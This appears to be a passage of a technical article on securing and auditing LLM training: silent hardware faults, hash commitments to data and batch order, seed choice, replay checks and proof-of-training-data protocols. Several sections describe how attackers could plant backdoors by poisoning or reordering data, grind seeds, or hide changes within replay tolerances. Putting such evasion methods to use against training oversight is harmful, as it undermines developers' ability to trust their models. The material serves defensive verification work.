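Chips sometimes compute a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*, although the training data may be intact. It can cause loss spikes or change the weights without any visible sign, so it makes strange signals harder to trace back to the data.

This problem is common enough to matter in large runs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at ByteDance that found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Most of the incidents set off none of the training software's own alarms.

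Hardware faults often don't recur when engineers repeat the same work. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs that ByteDance's engineers started from the same checkpoint after an unexplained loss spike. The first two runs had similar spikes, the next two were normal, and four later ones had spikes at different steps. A bad batch should cause trouble at the same step every time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

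A compromised loader could imitate this pattern by delivering a harmful batch the first time and the scheduled batch when the team repeats the run. To tell the two apart, the team would need hashes of the batches the ranks received in both runs. It would also need deterministic training, in which the same inputs always give exactly the same results. According to Zheng and colleagues, determinism had no measurable effect on training speed in ByteDance's production runs.

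Testing the GPUs separately doesn't settle the question, because many defective GPUs pass. Zheng and colleagues report that standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues say that hardware diagnostics miss about 30%. The figures may differ because they cover different tests and different faulty chips. Some faults also appear only rarely. When Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, only one run went wrong.

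Silent drift is harder to notice than a spike. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 faulty machines from a cloud provider and trained identical models on those and on healthy ones. In pretraining, the loss curves were nearly identical, but the weights moved steadily further apart. On one faulty machine, the weights matched those from the healthy machine exactly for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly.

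The drift looked much like the effect of a different data order. After fine-tuning on a set of reading-comprehension questions, models from most of the faulty machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2% of answers. Changing the shuffle seed on a healthy machine caused disagreement on 6.7%. The size of the difference in weights between two supposedly identical runs therefore won't show whether a chip or the data loader was responsible. But on one faulty machine, a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning left the model with an accuracy of zero.

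### Detectors and their false alarms

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped bits in a GPU's matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the loss, sometimes caused brief loss spikes or sudden jumps in the scores that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did more harm. In some runs the gradient norm rose from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in others it became infinite.

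Their detector tracks R, the typical size of a weight update in whichever group of weights is changing most. It raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ / (α√ΔG)

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average change during the early part of training, ΔG is any rise in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. A jump in the gradient norm lowers the threshold, so the detector reacts to smaller changes in R. After an alarm, the software computes the step again with the same data.

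Repeating the step could also help separate hardware faults from data faults. If the large update disappears, a chip probably made an error, and if it comes back, the team should examine the batch. In the study, the detector slowed training by about 1%, gave no false alarms in runs without faults, and returned the final loss to its normal level.

A later test by a competing group, *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It found that a version of this detector slowed training by 11–12% and, when each fault corrupted only ten values, prevented about 40% of the lasting increase in loss. A simple loss-spike alarm made almost no difference to faults of that size. *TrainSDC* also found that the faults with the largest immediate effect on the loss often did little lasting harm. In the forward pass, errors in the attention calculation that barely moved the loss at first did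 the most lasting damage.

Xia and colleagues published false-alarm rates for one part of their own system, which looks for a rank whose internal signals differ from those of the other ranks. They tried several thresholds on 200 steps without faults and on 48 faults of each size:

| Model | Threshold | Fault-free steps flagged | Faults in 10 values detected | Faults in 100,000 values detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
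| Llama 3.2-1B | Most sensitive | 16.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Chosen by the researchers | 0% | 35% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Most sensitive | 8.5% | 15% | 67% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Chosen by the researchers | 0% | 15% | 67% |

The most sensitive setting detected every fault on Llama, but it would have raised about 1,650 false alarms in the example run's 10,000 steps. With the chosen threshold, longer fault-free tests of both models gave one false alarm in 1,628 steps, or about six in the example run. Six false alarms are easy to tolerate if each one only requires repeating a training step. An alarm about the data takes more work because someone has to search the logs and decide whether an odd batch was due to chance, and a team that gets hundreds of these will probably stop investigating them. These detection rates also apply only to hardware faults. A harmful order made of genuine samples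 may produce gradients of ordinary size at every step, which this kind of detector would not flag.

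## Committing to the data and its order with cryptographic hashes

A harmful order can pass every statistical test, but it can't match a schedule that the team fixed before the run without the attacker's influence. If the ranks record a hash of every batch they receive, a separate machine can compare those hashes with the ones expected from the schedule. This comparison checks the data's content, coverage and order together. Chance alone can't cause a mismatch, although an accidental loader fault can.

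The idea goes back at least to *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a paper from the BSI, Germany's federal information security agency. In this proposal, the organisation that trains a model builds one hash tree from the hash of every sample, the random seeds, the sample numbers for each training step and the initial weights, then signs the root hash. An auditor who receives the same material can check that it produces the signed hash, and can repeat the training.

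The signature commits the organisation to one record of the order, but Berghoff's tree accepts any list of sample numbers, including one that someone arranged to cause harm. A team can prevent this by computing the order from a fixed rule instead of only recording it.

### The check, step by step

For the example run, the full procedure would look like this:

1. Before training, the team computes a SHA-256 hash of every sequence. Each hash takes up 32 bytes, so the 10 million hashes take up 320 megabytes.
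2. The team combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. Software hashes neighbouring pairs together, then pairs of the results, and so on until a single 32-byte root remains.
3. The team signs and publishes a manifest with the root, the number of sequences and the rule for building the schedule.
4. It derives the shuffle's seed from the root and a random number that nobody on the team could choose.
5. During the run, the ranks hash the sequences they receive and combine the results into one batch hash per step. The log for 10,000 steps takes up 320 kilobytes.
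6. A machine outside the cluster computes the schedule and the expected batch hashes, and compares them with the log.

The batch hash for step s is

Bₛ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₁₀₀₀)

where H is SHA-256, h₁ to h₁₀₀₀ are the hashes of the step's sequences in scheduled order, and ‖ joins them end to end. The outside machine already has every one of these hashes in the 320-megabyte list, so it doesn't need the training data. Computing the expected log for the whole run takes less than a second of hashing. The team can therefore examine the planned order before the run starts, and find a fault like Marin's before it spends anything on training. The outside machine should use its own implementation of the shuffle, because a tampered library on both sides would produce the same wrong schedule.

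If the loader delivers sequence 4,218 of shard 318 instead of 4,217, one of the thousand hashes changes and the batch hash doesn't match. If it swaps two batches, the check fails at both steps. A mismatch doesn't identify the wrong sequence, but the team can narrow it down to ten sequences by also keeping one hash per rank and step, which takes 32 megabytes for the run.

Moving sequences between ranks within a step changes the update only by rounding error, yet it would set off an alarm. A team can avoid such alarms by sorting the thousand hashes before combining them. The check then covers which sequences arrived at each step but not which rank got them.

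### What the tree adds

A single hash of the whole list would commit the team just as firmly as a Merkle root, but the tree also lets someone who has only the root check one sequence. The team sends that person the sequence and, for each level below the root, the neighboring hash needed to compute the next level up. The recipient computes the hashes up to the top and checks that the result matches the published root. A tree for 10 million sequences has 24 levels below the root, since 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ about 16.8 million. The proof therefore needs 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes, and reveals no other sequence.

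Proofs for all 10 million sequences would take up 7.7 gigabytes, so the list is better for a machine that checks the entire run. The whole tree takes up about 640 megabytes. Berghoff points out that giving each node four children instead of two saves about a third of that space. Each membership proof then grows to 36 hashes, three at each of 12 levels.

A carelessly built hash tree can give two different datasets the same root. The training ledger for data markets described in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) duplicates the last hash when a level of its tree has an odd number of them. A list of three items therefore has the same root as a list of four that repeats the third. In the example run, the first odd level has 78,125 hashes, each covering 128 sequences, so appending a second copy of the last 128 sequences would leave the root unchanged. Signing the number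 of sequences along with the root makes the added copy detectable.

The ledger's root also covers document identifiers instead of contents, so replacing a document's text under its old identifier would leave the root unchanged. One part of the design would be useful in any batch log. Each entry includes a hash of everything before it:

cₜ = H(cₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

Changing an old entry changes every later value of c. If the cluster sends the latest value to an outside machine every few minutes, an intruder can't rewrite the earlier part of the log unnoticed.

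### What to hash and sign

A sample's hash has to cover everything the model learns from, including labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car" in a collection of about 9,600 traffic recordings. The audio was unchanged, so hashes of the audio files alone would not have detected the attack. The resulting models mistook an average of 95.7% of the test trucks for cars over three seeds, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The changed labels made up only 0.5% of the data, but about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set.

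Each leaf of the Merkle tree in Dahme's defence combines a recording's identifier, its label and the hashes of the audio and of the features computed from it. Each pipeline stage signs its output with a private key, and the next stage checks the signature with the matching public key before using the data. The training program checks the tree's root before it loads anything and stops if the root doesn't match. Dahme uses a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, since people may need to rely on these records for a decade or more. Dahme also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log so that nobody can replace it later.

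These signatures catch changes between stages, but a compromised stage can still sign its own bad output. The signing key for the final manifest should therefore be on a machine that the pipeline's operators don't control. Dahme's check also happens before training, and the design doesn't cover the order in which samples later arrive.

Berghoff stresses that a team also needs separate methods for finding samples that were already poisoned when it hashed them.

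### Hashing where the rank receives the data

The rank's own code has to compute the hashes, because a compromised loader has access to the schedule and could log the expected hashes no matter what data it delivered.

The rank also needs to copy each batch into private memory, hash that copy and train on it. As Böther and colleagues explain, PyTorch's workers hand their results to the training process through shared memory. Without a private copy, a compromised worker that kept its access could alter a batch after the rank had hashed it.

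Malicious code inside the training process is harder to detect, because it can replace the hashing function or change the batch after the check. Exposing it requires repeating the training step on another machine and comparing the resulting weights.

Hashing tokenized text takes very little time compared with training on it. Marin's usual batch of 8,192 sequences contains about 33.6 million tokens, or 128 mebibytes at four bytes per token. One processor core hashing a gigabyte per second needs about 0.13 seconds for the batch. If 1,024 ranks each hash their own share at that speed, they need about 0.13 milliseconds. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same batch takes roughly 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is about 16 seconds on 1,024 accelerators that each perform 400 trillion operations per second.

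Video takes far more computation to hash. One core could hash the compressed version of Sun and colleagues' robot-training recording in about three milliseconds, but would need 24 seconds for the processed version, which takes up 22.2 gibibytes. Hashing a batch of 100 processed recordings of that size would take 40 minutes of processor time at every step. A team would probably hash the compressed files instead and make sure that it can repeat the decoding exactly.

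### Data that change on the way

If the pipeline tokenizes, packs or augments data during the run, the outside machine has to repeat those operations to compute the expected hashes. The operations must therefore be deterministic, which requires fixed software versions and random choices generated from a recorded seed.

Small programming mistakes can break determinism without any visible error, so Böther and colleagues built a checking tool into Zephon. The tool inspects the code of any operation a user adds, runs the operation on synthetic samples and flags it if the output varies. The training team should also record which preprocessing code it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a Merkle tree in which each sample's leaf includes the sample's source, its licence and a digest of the preprocessing.

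A team that can't make an operation deterministic can hash its input and output. The input hash confirms that the right records went in, and the output hash confirms that the rank received exactly what came out. Neither hash confirms that the operation worked correctly, so the team would have to keep some of the outputs and inspect them.

Tokenizing and packing everything before hashing is simpler, and the manifest then lists the exact sequences the ranks will receive. Böther and colleagues object that reprocessing a petabyte-scale dataset after every change is too expensive, and that fully processed video is too large to store. For text, the expense is mainly a problem during experiments, when developers keep changing filters and mixtures. The final run needs only one finished version, or a few if the team changes the mixture partway through.

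### Who chooses the seed

The comparison shows that the ranks received the scheduled order, but somebody may have chosen the seed for the order it produces. An attacker who cares only about where a few samples land can find a useful seed quickly. Suppose the attacker has planted three sequences in the example dataset and wants them all to arrive within a particular 1% of the run. About one random shuffle in a million does this. With a reversible formula such as a Feistel network, a computer can compute the three positions almost instantly, so trying a million seeds takes seconds.

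A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker who tried them all would almost certainly find an order that puts four chosen sequences in that 1%, and would have about a one-in-three chance of finding one that puts five there. The attacker couldn't find a seed that puts 250 sequences there or sorts the dataset by loss. Choosing a seed therefore gives an attacker much less control than rewriting the schedule, though it leaves no trace in the batch log.

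Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, derive the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the samples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. The researchers were concerned about trainers who might lie to an auditor about their data by synthesising samples, or reordering genuine ones, to produce a false training history that ends at the same weights. With this formula, changing one bit of one sample completely changes the order, so the trainer can't tailor samples to the step at which the model will see them. An auditor can recompute the order from the hashes alone.

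Choi and colleagues let the trainer choose r so that it can run several experiments with different seeds, which also allows a search through 4.3 billion orders. A determined trainer could get even more tries by listing the samples in a different initial sequence, since that changes the seed too. To rule out such searches, the final random input has to come from outside and arrive after the team has fixed the data. The main options compare as follows:

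| Method | What it prevents | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The team publishes a hash of its seed before training | Changing the seed later | The team can try many seeds before it publishes |
| Several parties publish hashes of secret random numbers, then reveal the numbers, and the seed is a hash of them all | Choosing the seed, as long as one party is honest | The last party to reveal sees the result first and can refuse |
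| The team publishes the Merkle root, then takes a later value from a public randomness beacon | Choosing the seed, as long as the beacon is honest | Anyone can compute the order in advance |

In the second method, each party publishes a hash of its number before any numbers are revealed, so no one can adjust their number after seeing the others. A party can still force a new draw by refusing to reveal its number, which in effect gives it a second try. That is a small advantage compared with a million tries, and the other parties can see who refused.

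A randomness beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. The US standards institute NIST runs one that issues a value every minute, and the drand network splits the task among several organisations so that none can control the result alone. The team has to publish its root before the beacon's value appears. If it already knew the value, it could keep making trivial edits to the dataset until the derived order suited it.

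To keep the order secret during the run, the team can publish the root together with a hash of a long secret number. It then computes the seed from the root, the secret and a later beacon value, and reveals the secret after the run. This prevents outsiders from predicting the order and the team from choosing it. The published record should include every seed drawn this way, since a team could otherwise start ten runs with properly drawn seeds and report only the best one.

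A trainer who changes the data during a run has to make a new commitment. Choi and colleagues suggest deriving a new seed for each new batch of data, as long as the batch is large enough that the trainer can't search through its possible orders. Their method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates training data during the run and the trainer can't hash it in advance.

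### Proving the order without revealing the data

An outside auditor who recomputes the schedule learns which samples the model saw at each step. Some trainers can't allow that, for example because the data are confidential. Akgül and colleagues offer two ways to select batches for fine-tuning. In the public mode, anyone with the seed and the step number can compute which samples belong in the batch, and the trainer supplies Merkle proofs that those samples are in the committed dataset. In the private mode, the trainer gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the samples belong to the dataset, without revealing which ones.

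The trainer can also prove that it kept to quotas, such as a limit on how many samples of one language it used per epoch. Before training, it can register hashes of the dataset, the initial model and the training rules with an independent notary. The rules state whether a sample can appear twice and how the trainer chooses its seed, but the design doesn't require any particular way of choosing it.

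The private mode seems to give weaker assurance about order than the public mode, in which the auditor can recompute the selection. The private mode's selection proof covers membership, and its quotas set upper limits, but neither seems to let an auditor check whether the trainer deliberately picked the hidden samples.

The system also proves that the trainer computed each weight update correctly, which takes much more computation than comparing hashes. Creating the proof for one step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds with sequences of 2,048 tokens, even though training changed only small matrices added to the model. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four days. Checking the final combined proof took less than 200 milliseconds.

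### Official guidance

Governments already recommend hashing and signing training data. The main international document is *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet that the US National Security Agency released in May with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses the sheet to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

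The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), lists cryptographic hashes and checksums for data in storage and transit, and digital signatures for each revision. According to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the agencies also want developers to keep training data in append-only, signed databases with a record of every change. They warn about the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, which use expired domains and maliciously timed Wikipedia edits.

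The AI data security guidance released by the NSA doesn't appear to cover the order of data. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists the ten recommended practices, and none of the headings mentions order, shuffling or seeds. A team could follow all the advice on hashes and signatures and still not notice a loader that sorts genuine samples by loss. The append-only, signed database that the agencies recommend for data would also suit a seed commitment and a batch log.

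## Checking after training which data was used, and when

To catch malicious code inside the training process, which batch hashes can miss, the team has to recompute parts of the run on another machine and compare the results. This check is known as *replay*:

1. During the run, the team saves checkpoints, which hold the weights and the optimizer's stored averages, and keeps its log of batches. It stores both out of the cluster's reach.
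2. After the run, it picks some training steps at random.
3. A separate machine loads the checkpoint from just before a chosen step, takes the scheduled sequences from a trusted copy of the dataset and computes the update.
4. The machine compares the resulting weights with those the cluster saved after the same step.

Replay takes far more computation than comparing hashes, because each replayed step takes as much as the original. For Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, a step takes roughly 16 seconds on 1,024 accelerators. A spare machine with eight accelerators would need about 34 minutes to replay one step, or 57 hours for 100 steps.

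Storage is another limit. If each weight and each of its two Adam averages takes four bytes, one checkpoint of such a model takes up 384 gigabytes. Saving a checkpoint at each of 10,000 steps would need 3.8 petabytes.

### The odds of finding an altered step

If an attacker altered a fraction f of the steps, replaying k random steps finds at least one of them with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose the attacker altered 50 of the example run's 10,000 steps, so f is 0.005. Replaying 100 steps has about a 39% chance of finding at least one altered step, and replaying 600 has about a 95% chance. The formula allows the same step to be picked more than once, but picking 600 different steps raises the chance by less than half a percentage point.

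Some attacks need far fewer steps. Shumailov and colleagues used three to five rigged batches to plant backdoors in most of their small image classifiers. If an attacker altered only five of the 10,000 steps, replaying 100 would find at least one altered step about 5% of the time, and replaying 600 would do so about a quarter of the time. The team would have to replay about 4,500 different steps to reach 95%.

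A team that saves a checkpoint only every 100 steps has to replay whole segments between checkpoints. Replaying six randomly chosen segments covers 600 steps. If the 50 altered steps are scattered across the run, the chance of finding at least one is still about 95%, but if they all fall in one segment, it drops to 6%. The team should therefore also replay any segments with unusual training signals.

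### Rounding errors and tolerances

Two machines that both run the same training step correctly can still get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the first sum is rounded to 16,777,216, but it gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. Different accelerators and clusters of different sizes add up the same numbers in different orders.

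Most replay protocols therefore accept any result within a tolerance. Choi and colleagues use a relative distance:

distance = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ stands for the weights at the start of the segment, W for the weights the trainer saved at its end, and Ŵ for the weights from the replay. A tolerance of 0.01 would let W and Ŵ differ by up to 1% of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

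An attacker can hide a change to the data within the tolerance that replay allows for rounding errors. Replacing one sequence in a batch of 1,000 changes the average gradient by only a thousandth of the difference between the two sequences' gradients. If ordinary rounding errors are about that large, replay can't detect the swap.

Changes of order are especially easy to hide between distant checkpoints. In the earlier example with one weight and two batches, and a learning rate of 0.01, the two orders give weights that differ by 0.05 after the first step but by only 0.0008 after both. Comparing the weights after every step would therefore reveal a gap over 60 times larger than comparing them only at the end. With momentum, the gap at the end would be larger.

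A team that replays its own run may not need a tolerance. It can use the same type of accelerator, deterministic software and the same order of additions as the cluster, so that a replay of an untampered run matches exactly. A faulty chip could still cause a mismatch, so the team should repeat a failed replay on a second machine before concluding that the data differed.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

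Researchers developed most replay protocols to catch dishonest trainers. The best-known early one, *proof-of-learning*, dates from 2021 and was meant to settle disputes over who owned a model. The owner gives a verifier the training data, their order and a series of checkpoints. The verifier looks for sudden jumps in the weights or the validation loss, then retrains from some of the checkpoints to see whether each leads to the next. Someone who had stolen only the final weights would not have this history.

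The protocol needed to resist only forgers who used less computation than the original run, and other researchers soon found ways to forge a training history. A forger can pick starting weights that look random but lie close to the stolen model, or add noise to training samples so that their gradients move the weights towards that model.

In 2023, Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, which they call *proof-of-training-data*. The trainer has to show which data produced a model, and the verifier should catch false claims even from a trainer with plenty of computing power. They derive the seed from hashes of the data, which rules out both forgeries because the seed fixes the initial weights as well as the order of the data.

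To detect other false histories, the researchers measure how well a model remembers a sample d:

M(d, W) = average validation loss − loss on d

Researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a sample, then gradually fell. Checking 1% of the samples for this pattern takes about 1.3% of the original training computation, plus whatever any retraining requires.

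The researchers then simulated four kinds of false history:

| False history | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The start of one run joined to the end of another | The weights jump, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The model doesn't remember the data claimed for those segments, although the validation loss looks normal |
| Claimed data left out of training | Too many samples show no rise in M, even with only 5% of the data missing |
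| Undeclared data added | Retraining the segment gives different weights |

The memory test can't reveal added data because the verifier doesn't have the extra samples to test. Retraining did reveal it, when the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind and when they added 5% of computer code. But the verifier has to choose the right segment to retrain, and a modest addition to a few segments could go undetected. The researchers say their method can't yet find inserted backdoors or small edits made directly to the weights. They also suggest a trainer might hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

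Their protocol includes a separate test of data order. The verifier takes samples that the schedule assigns to one segment and counts how many had a larger rise in M over that segment than the median training sample. If the schedule is false, each sample has a 50% chance of exceeding the median, and a count of at least 70 out of 100 would occur about once in 25,000 tests.

This test can show only which segment a sample belongs to. In the GPT-2 experiment, an attacker could have rearranged the batches within any 1,000 steps without affecting the result.

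### A signed record of every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that leaves the choice of steps to chance while the run is in progress. They designed it so that readers of a machine-learning paper could check which data a model was trained on without repeating the run. For each update, the system records

- a compact sketch of the weights before and after the update
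- a hash of the optimizer's stored averages before and after it
- hashes of the batch.

The system signs each record together with a hash of the previous one, and uses each signing key only once. Once the record of an update is complete, the system uses a pseudorandom draw to choose whether to replay that update. The trainer can't predict the draw, so it can't limit its cheating to steps that the system won't check. Because the draw comes so soon, the system can keep the data needed for a replay in memory and discard it if there is no replay.

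To make the sketch, the system multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q and hashes the product:

r = θQ

A change δ to one row of θ leaves the sketch unchanged only if δQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that, if Q has l columns, any such change must alter more than l weights in that row, so an attacker can't hide a change by editing just a few weights. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so they tested separately how rounding affects the sketch.

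The system also computes a short hash of every run of L consecutive tokens in a batch. Anyone with a passage of at least L tokens can search the record for it. A search like this might have found the GSM8K questions in Marin's training data, though not reworded versions of them.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They inserted, removed or substituted sequences at points spread evenly through training, and replayed 1% of the updates. The system was nearly certain to detect these changes in the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. In another test, they took a finished model with 100 million parameters and searched for weight changes that would alter its answers but leave the sketch unchanged. The sketch detected all the changes they report.

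For a model with 2.02 billion parameters split across two GPUs, the system multiplied run time by at most 1.19 and memory use by at most 1.11. It copied the data for possible replays while the GPUs communicated with each other, which hid much of the delay.

Replaying 1% of updates misses most short attacks. If an altered batch changes Adam's averages, as it normally would, replaying that step exposes it, so each altered step has a 1% chance of being discovered. An attacker who slips undeclared poison into 250 separate steps has a 92% chance of being caught, but the chance is only 5% if they alter five steps. Detection is much less likely when a change affects only the weights and also escapes the sketch, because the system then compares just one random weight. If the attacker altered 21 of the 2.02 billion weights, replaying the step would expose the change only about once in 100 million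 times.

The record is also only as trustworthy as the program that signs it. That program runs on the trainer's machine, inside an obfuscated virtual machine, one deliberately made hard to understand or modify. Liu and Sharma assume that an attacker can't forge its behaviour, copy its code or change it undetected. Cryptographic proofs of correct execution could replace this assumption, but would slow the system down. Liu and Sharma describe their protection of the Python code around the virtual machine as "best-effort".

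### Checks on hired providers

Some protocols protect a customer who pays a cloud provider to train a model. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on fine-tuning. The customer publishes the data, their order, the random seeds and all other settings. The provider trains the model and publishes a Merkle root that commits the provider to its checkpoints. The protocol waits for this commitment before randomly choosing which intervals a committee will replay.

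The committee computes two gradients on the same batch, one at the provider's end point and one at its own, and compares the spread of their differences with a limit set in advance from honest replays on different accelerators. Su and colleagues compare gradients rather than weights because steps such as gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, can make tampering less visible in the weights. They use the whole spread because a single average could hide large differences in a few places.

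The researchers measured the spread for language, image and diffusion models on ten types of GPU. When they set the limit from 100 honest steps, up to 0.43% of the next 3,000 honest steps failed the check. At that rate, an audit of 100 steps would raise a false alarm about 35% of the time, nearly as often as it would find at least one of 50 altered steps in a run of 10,000. For practical use, they therefore tripled the limit, which reduces false alarms but lets an attacker make larger changes without failing the check.

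Even with the tripled limit, none of the researchers' attacks on their own system succeeded. These included skipping part of a batch, using outdated updates, tampering with the data and adding changes designed to stay just within the limit. In the same tests, the last kind of attack got past proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and a third method at least once each. The researchers don't list reordering among the types of attack.

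With checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, their system needed 1,996 times less storage than with a checkpoint at every step, and checking added 14.3% to the computation. Such long intervals seem poorly suited to detecting reordered data, because much of the difference between two orders can disappear by the end of an interval.

The third method in the comparison is from *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025). It suits customers who can't replay any of the training themselves. The customer divides the training run into short sub-runs, sends them to one main provider and has other providers repeat a random selection. Honest providers should return similar models, while one that inserts a backdoor should return an outlier. In a test where half the providers were malicious, each inserting its own backdoor, the method correctly identified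 99.6% of them. It assumes that the providers don't cooperate or use the same backdoor.

Jia and colleagues mention that reordering alone can plant a backdoor, but the attacks they tested all use altered inputs. They also list data order as an ordinary cause of variation between honest providers. If each provider shuffles the data differently, the comparison has to tolerate differences in order, including harmful ones. A customer could avoid this by sending every provider the same schedule.

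### When the training team is the victim

An attack on a data pipeline changes who has a reason to lie. The training team wants to know what happened, while the loader, a worker or the storage provider may be hiding something. The protocols differ in how well they fit this situation, mainly because their replays get the data from different places:

| Protocol | Who might cheat | Data used in the replay |
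|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | The trainer | The declared dataset, in the order computed from its hashes |
| Training Witnesses | The trainer | The batch that the training program declared |
| OVIG | A hired provider | The published dataset, in the published order |
| Replicated execution | A hired provider | The dataset that the customer sends out |

Suppose a compromised loader delivers sequence 4,218 when the schedule calls for 4,217, and the training program correctly reports what it received. With Training Witnesses, the replay would also use 4,218, so the weights would match and every signature would be valid. The team would discover the swap only by comparing the recorded batch hash with the schedule. A replay that takes sequence 4,217 from a trusted copy would produce different weights, though the difference from swapping one sequence in a thousand might not exceed the tolerance.

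The team has no reason to forge its own training history, so it doesn't need many of the protections against dishonest trainers, such as an obfuscated signing program or financial penalties. It can show the checker all its data and choose software that makes exact replay possible. Random selection, chained records and recomputation from checkpoints are still useful.

However, the attacker may now control systems that the checker relies on. If the replay machine reads from the same poisoned cache or uses the same tampered augmentation library, it will reproduce the altered batch and report a match. For the same reason, three cloud providers that read from one compromised bucket would produce matching results. The replay therefore needs separately obtained software and its own copy of the data, which the team has checked against the signed manifest. The team also has to keep checkpoints where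 the pipeline's operators can't edit them.

Even an exact replay will faithfully reproduce an attack that was already in the hashed dataset or in the choice of seed.

### Traces of the order in a finished model

A finished language model contains some evidence of the order of its training data. Models tend to retain recent training data better than older data, so they usually assign slightly higher probabilities to texts they were trained on later. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to test whether someone has built a product on another developer's model. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new.

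The test computes the likelihood that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the developer's training data, then the rank correlation between those likelihoods and the training order. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's, the correlation should be close to zero.

The researchers applied the test to over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value, which is the probability that an unrelated model would show such a strong correlation by chance, was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

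The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With n texts, chance produces correlations of around 1/√n. A real correlation of 0.01 would therefore be indistinguishable from chance with 10,000 texts, but about ten standard deviations from zero with a million. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and correcting for this by subtracting an independent model's likelihoods cut the number of texts needed about tenfold.

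The test also revealed an apparent error in a public training record. According to its documentation, one Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset. The model's likelihoods did not correlate significantly with the order of that version, but they did correlate with the order of the original dataset (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). Kuditipudi and colleagues concluded that the model had probably trained on the original. A training team could run the same test on its own model to check that it saw the data in roughly the recorded order.

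A local change of order would be much harder to detect. Suppose the correlation would be 0.05 in an honest run, and an attacker shuffles a stretch that makes up a fraction q of the run. The recorded order would still have a correlation of about 1 − q³ with the true order. Shuffling 5% of the run would therefore lower the measured correlation from 0.05 to about 0.04999, and shuffling half would lower it to about 0.044. A test with a million texts could measure the drop to 0.044, but the team wouldn't know what value to expect from an honest run.

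Testing only the suspicious stretch doesn't help much either. If a model's memory fades at a steady rate, the correlation within 5% of the run would be about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Even if the team tested all 500,000 sequences in that stretch of the example run, the expected correlation would be less than two standard deviations from zero. The trace is stronger for recent data, although Choi and colleagues found that memorisation weakened near the end of training as the learning rate fell.

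The order of training data also leaves traces in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each name with a random string so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. When they averaged the activations for the people in each set, the six averages lay along a line in the order in which the model was trained on the sets.

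A simple classifier using the activations distinguished people in the first set from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people who weren't in its own training data. It was less accurate on neighbouring sets, especially early ones. After 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, its accuracy at distinguishing the first set from the last fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

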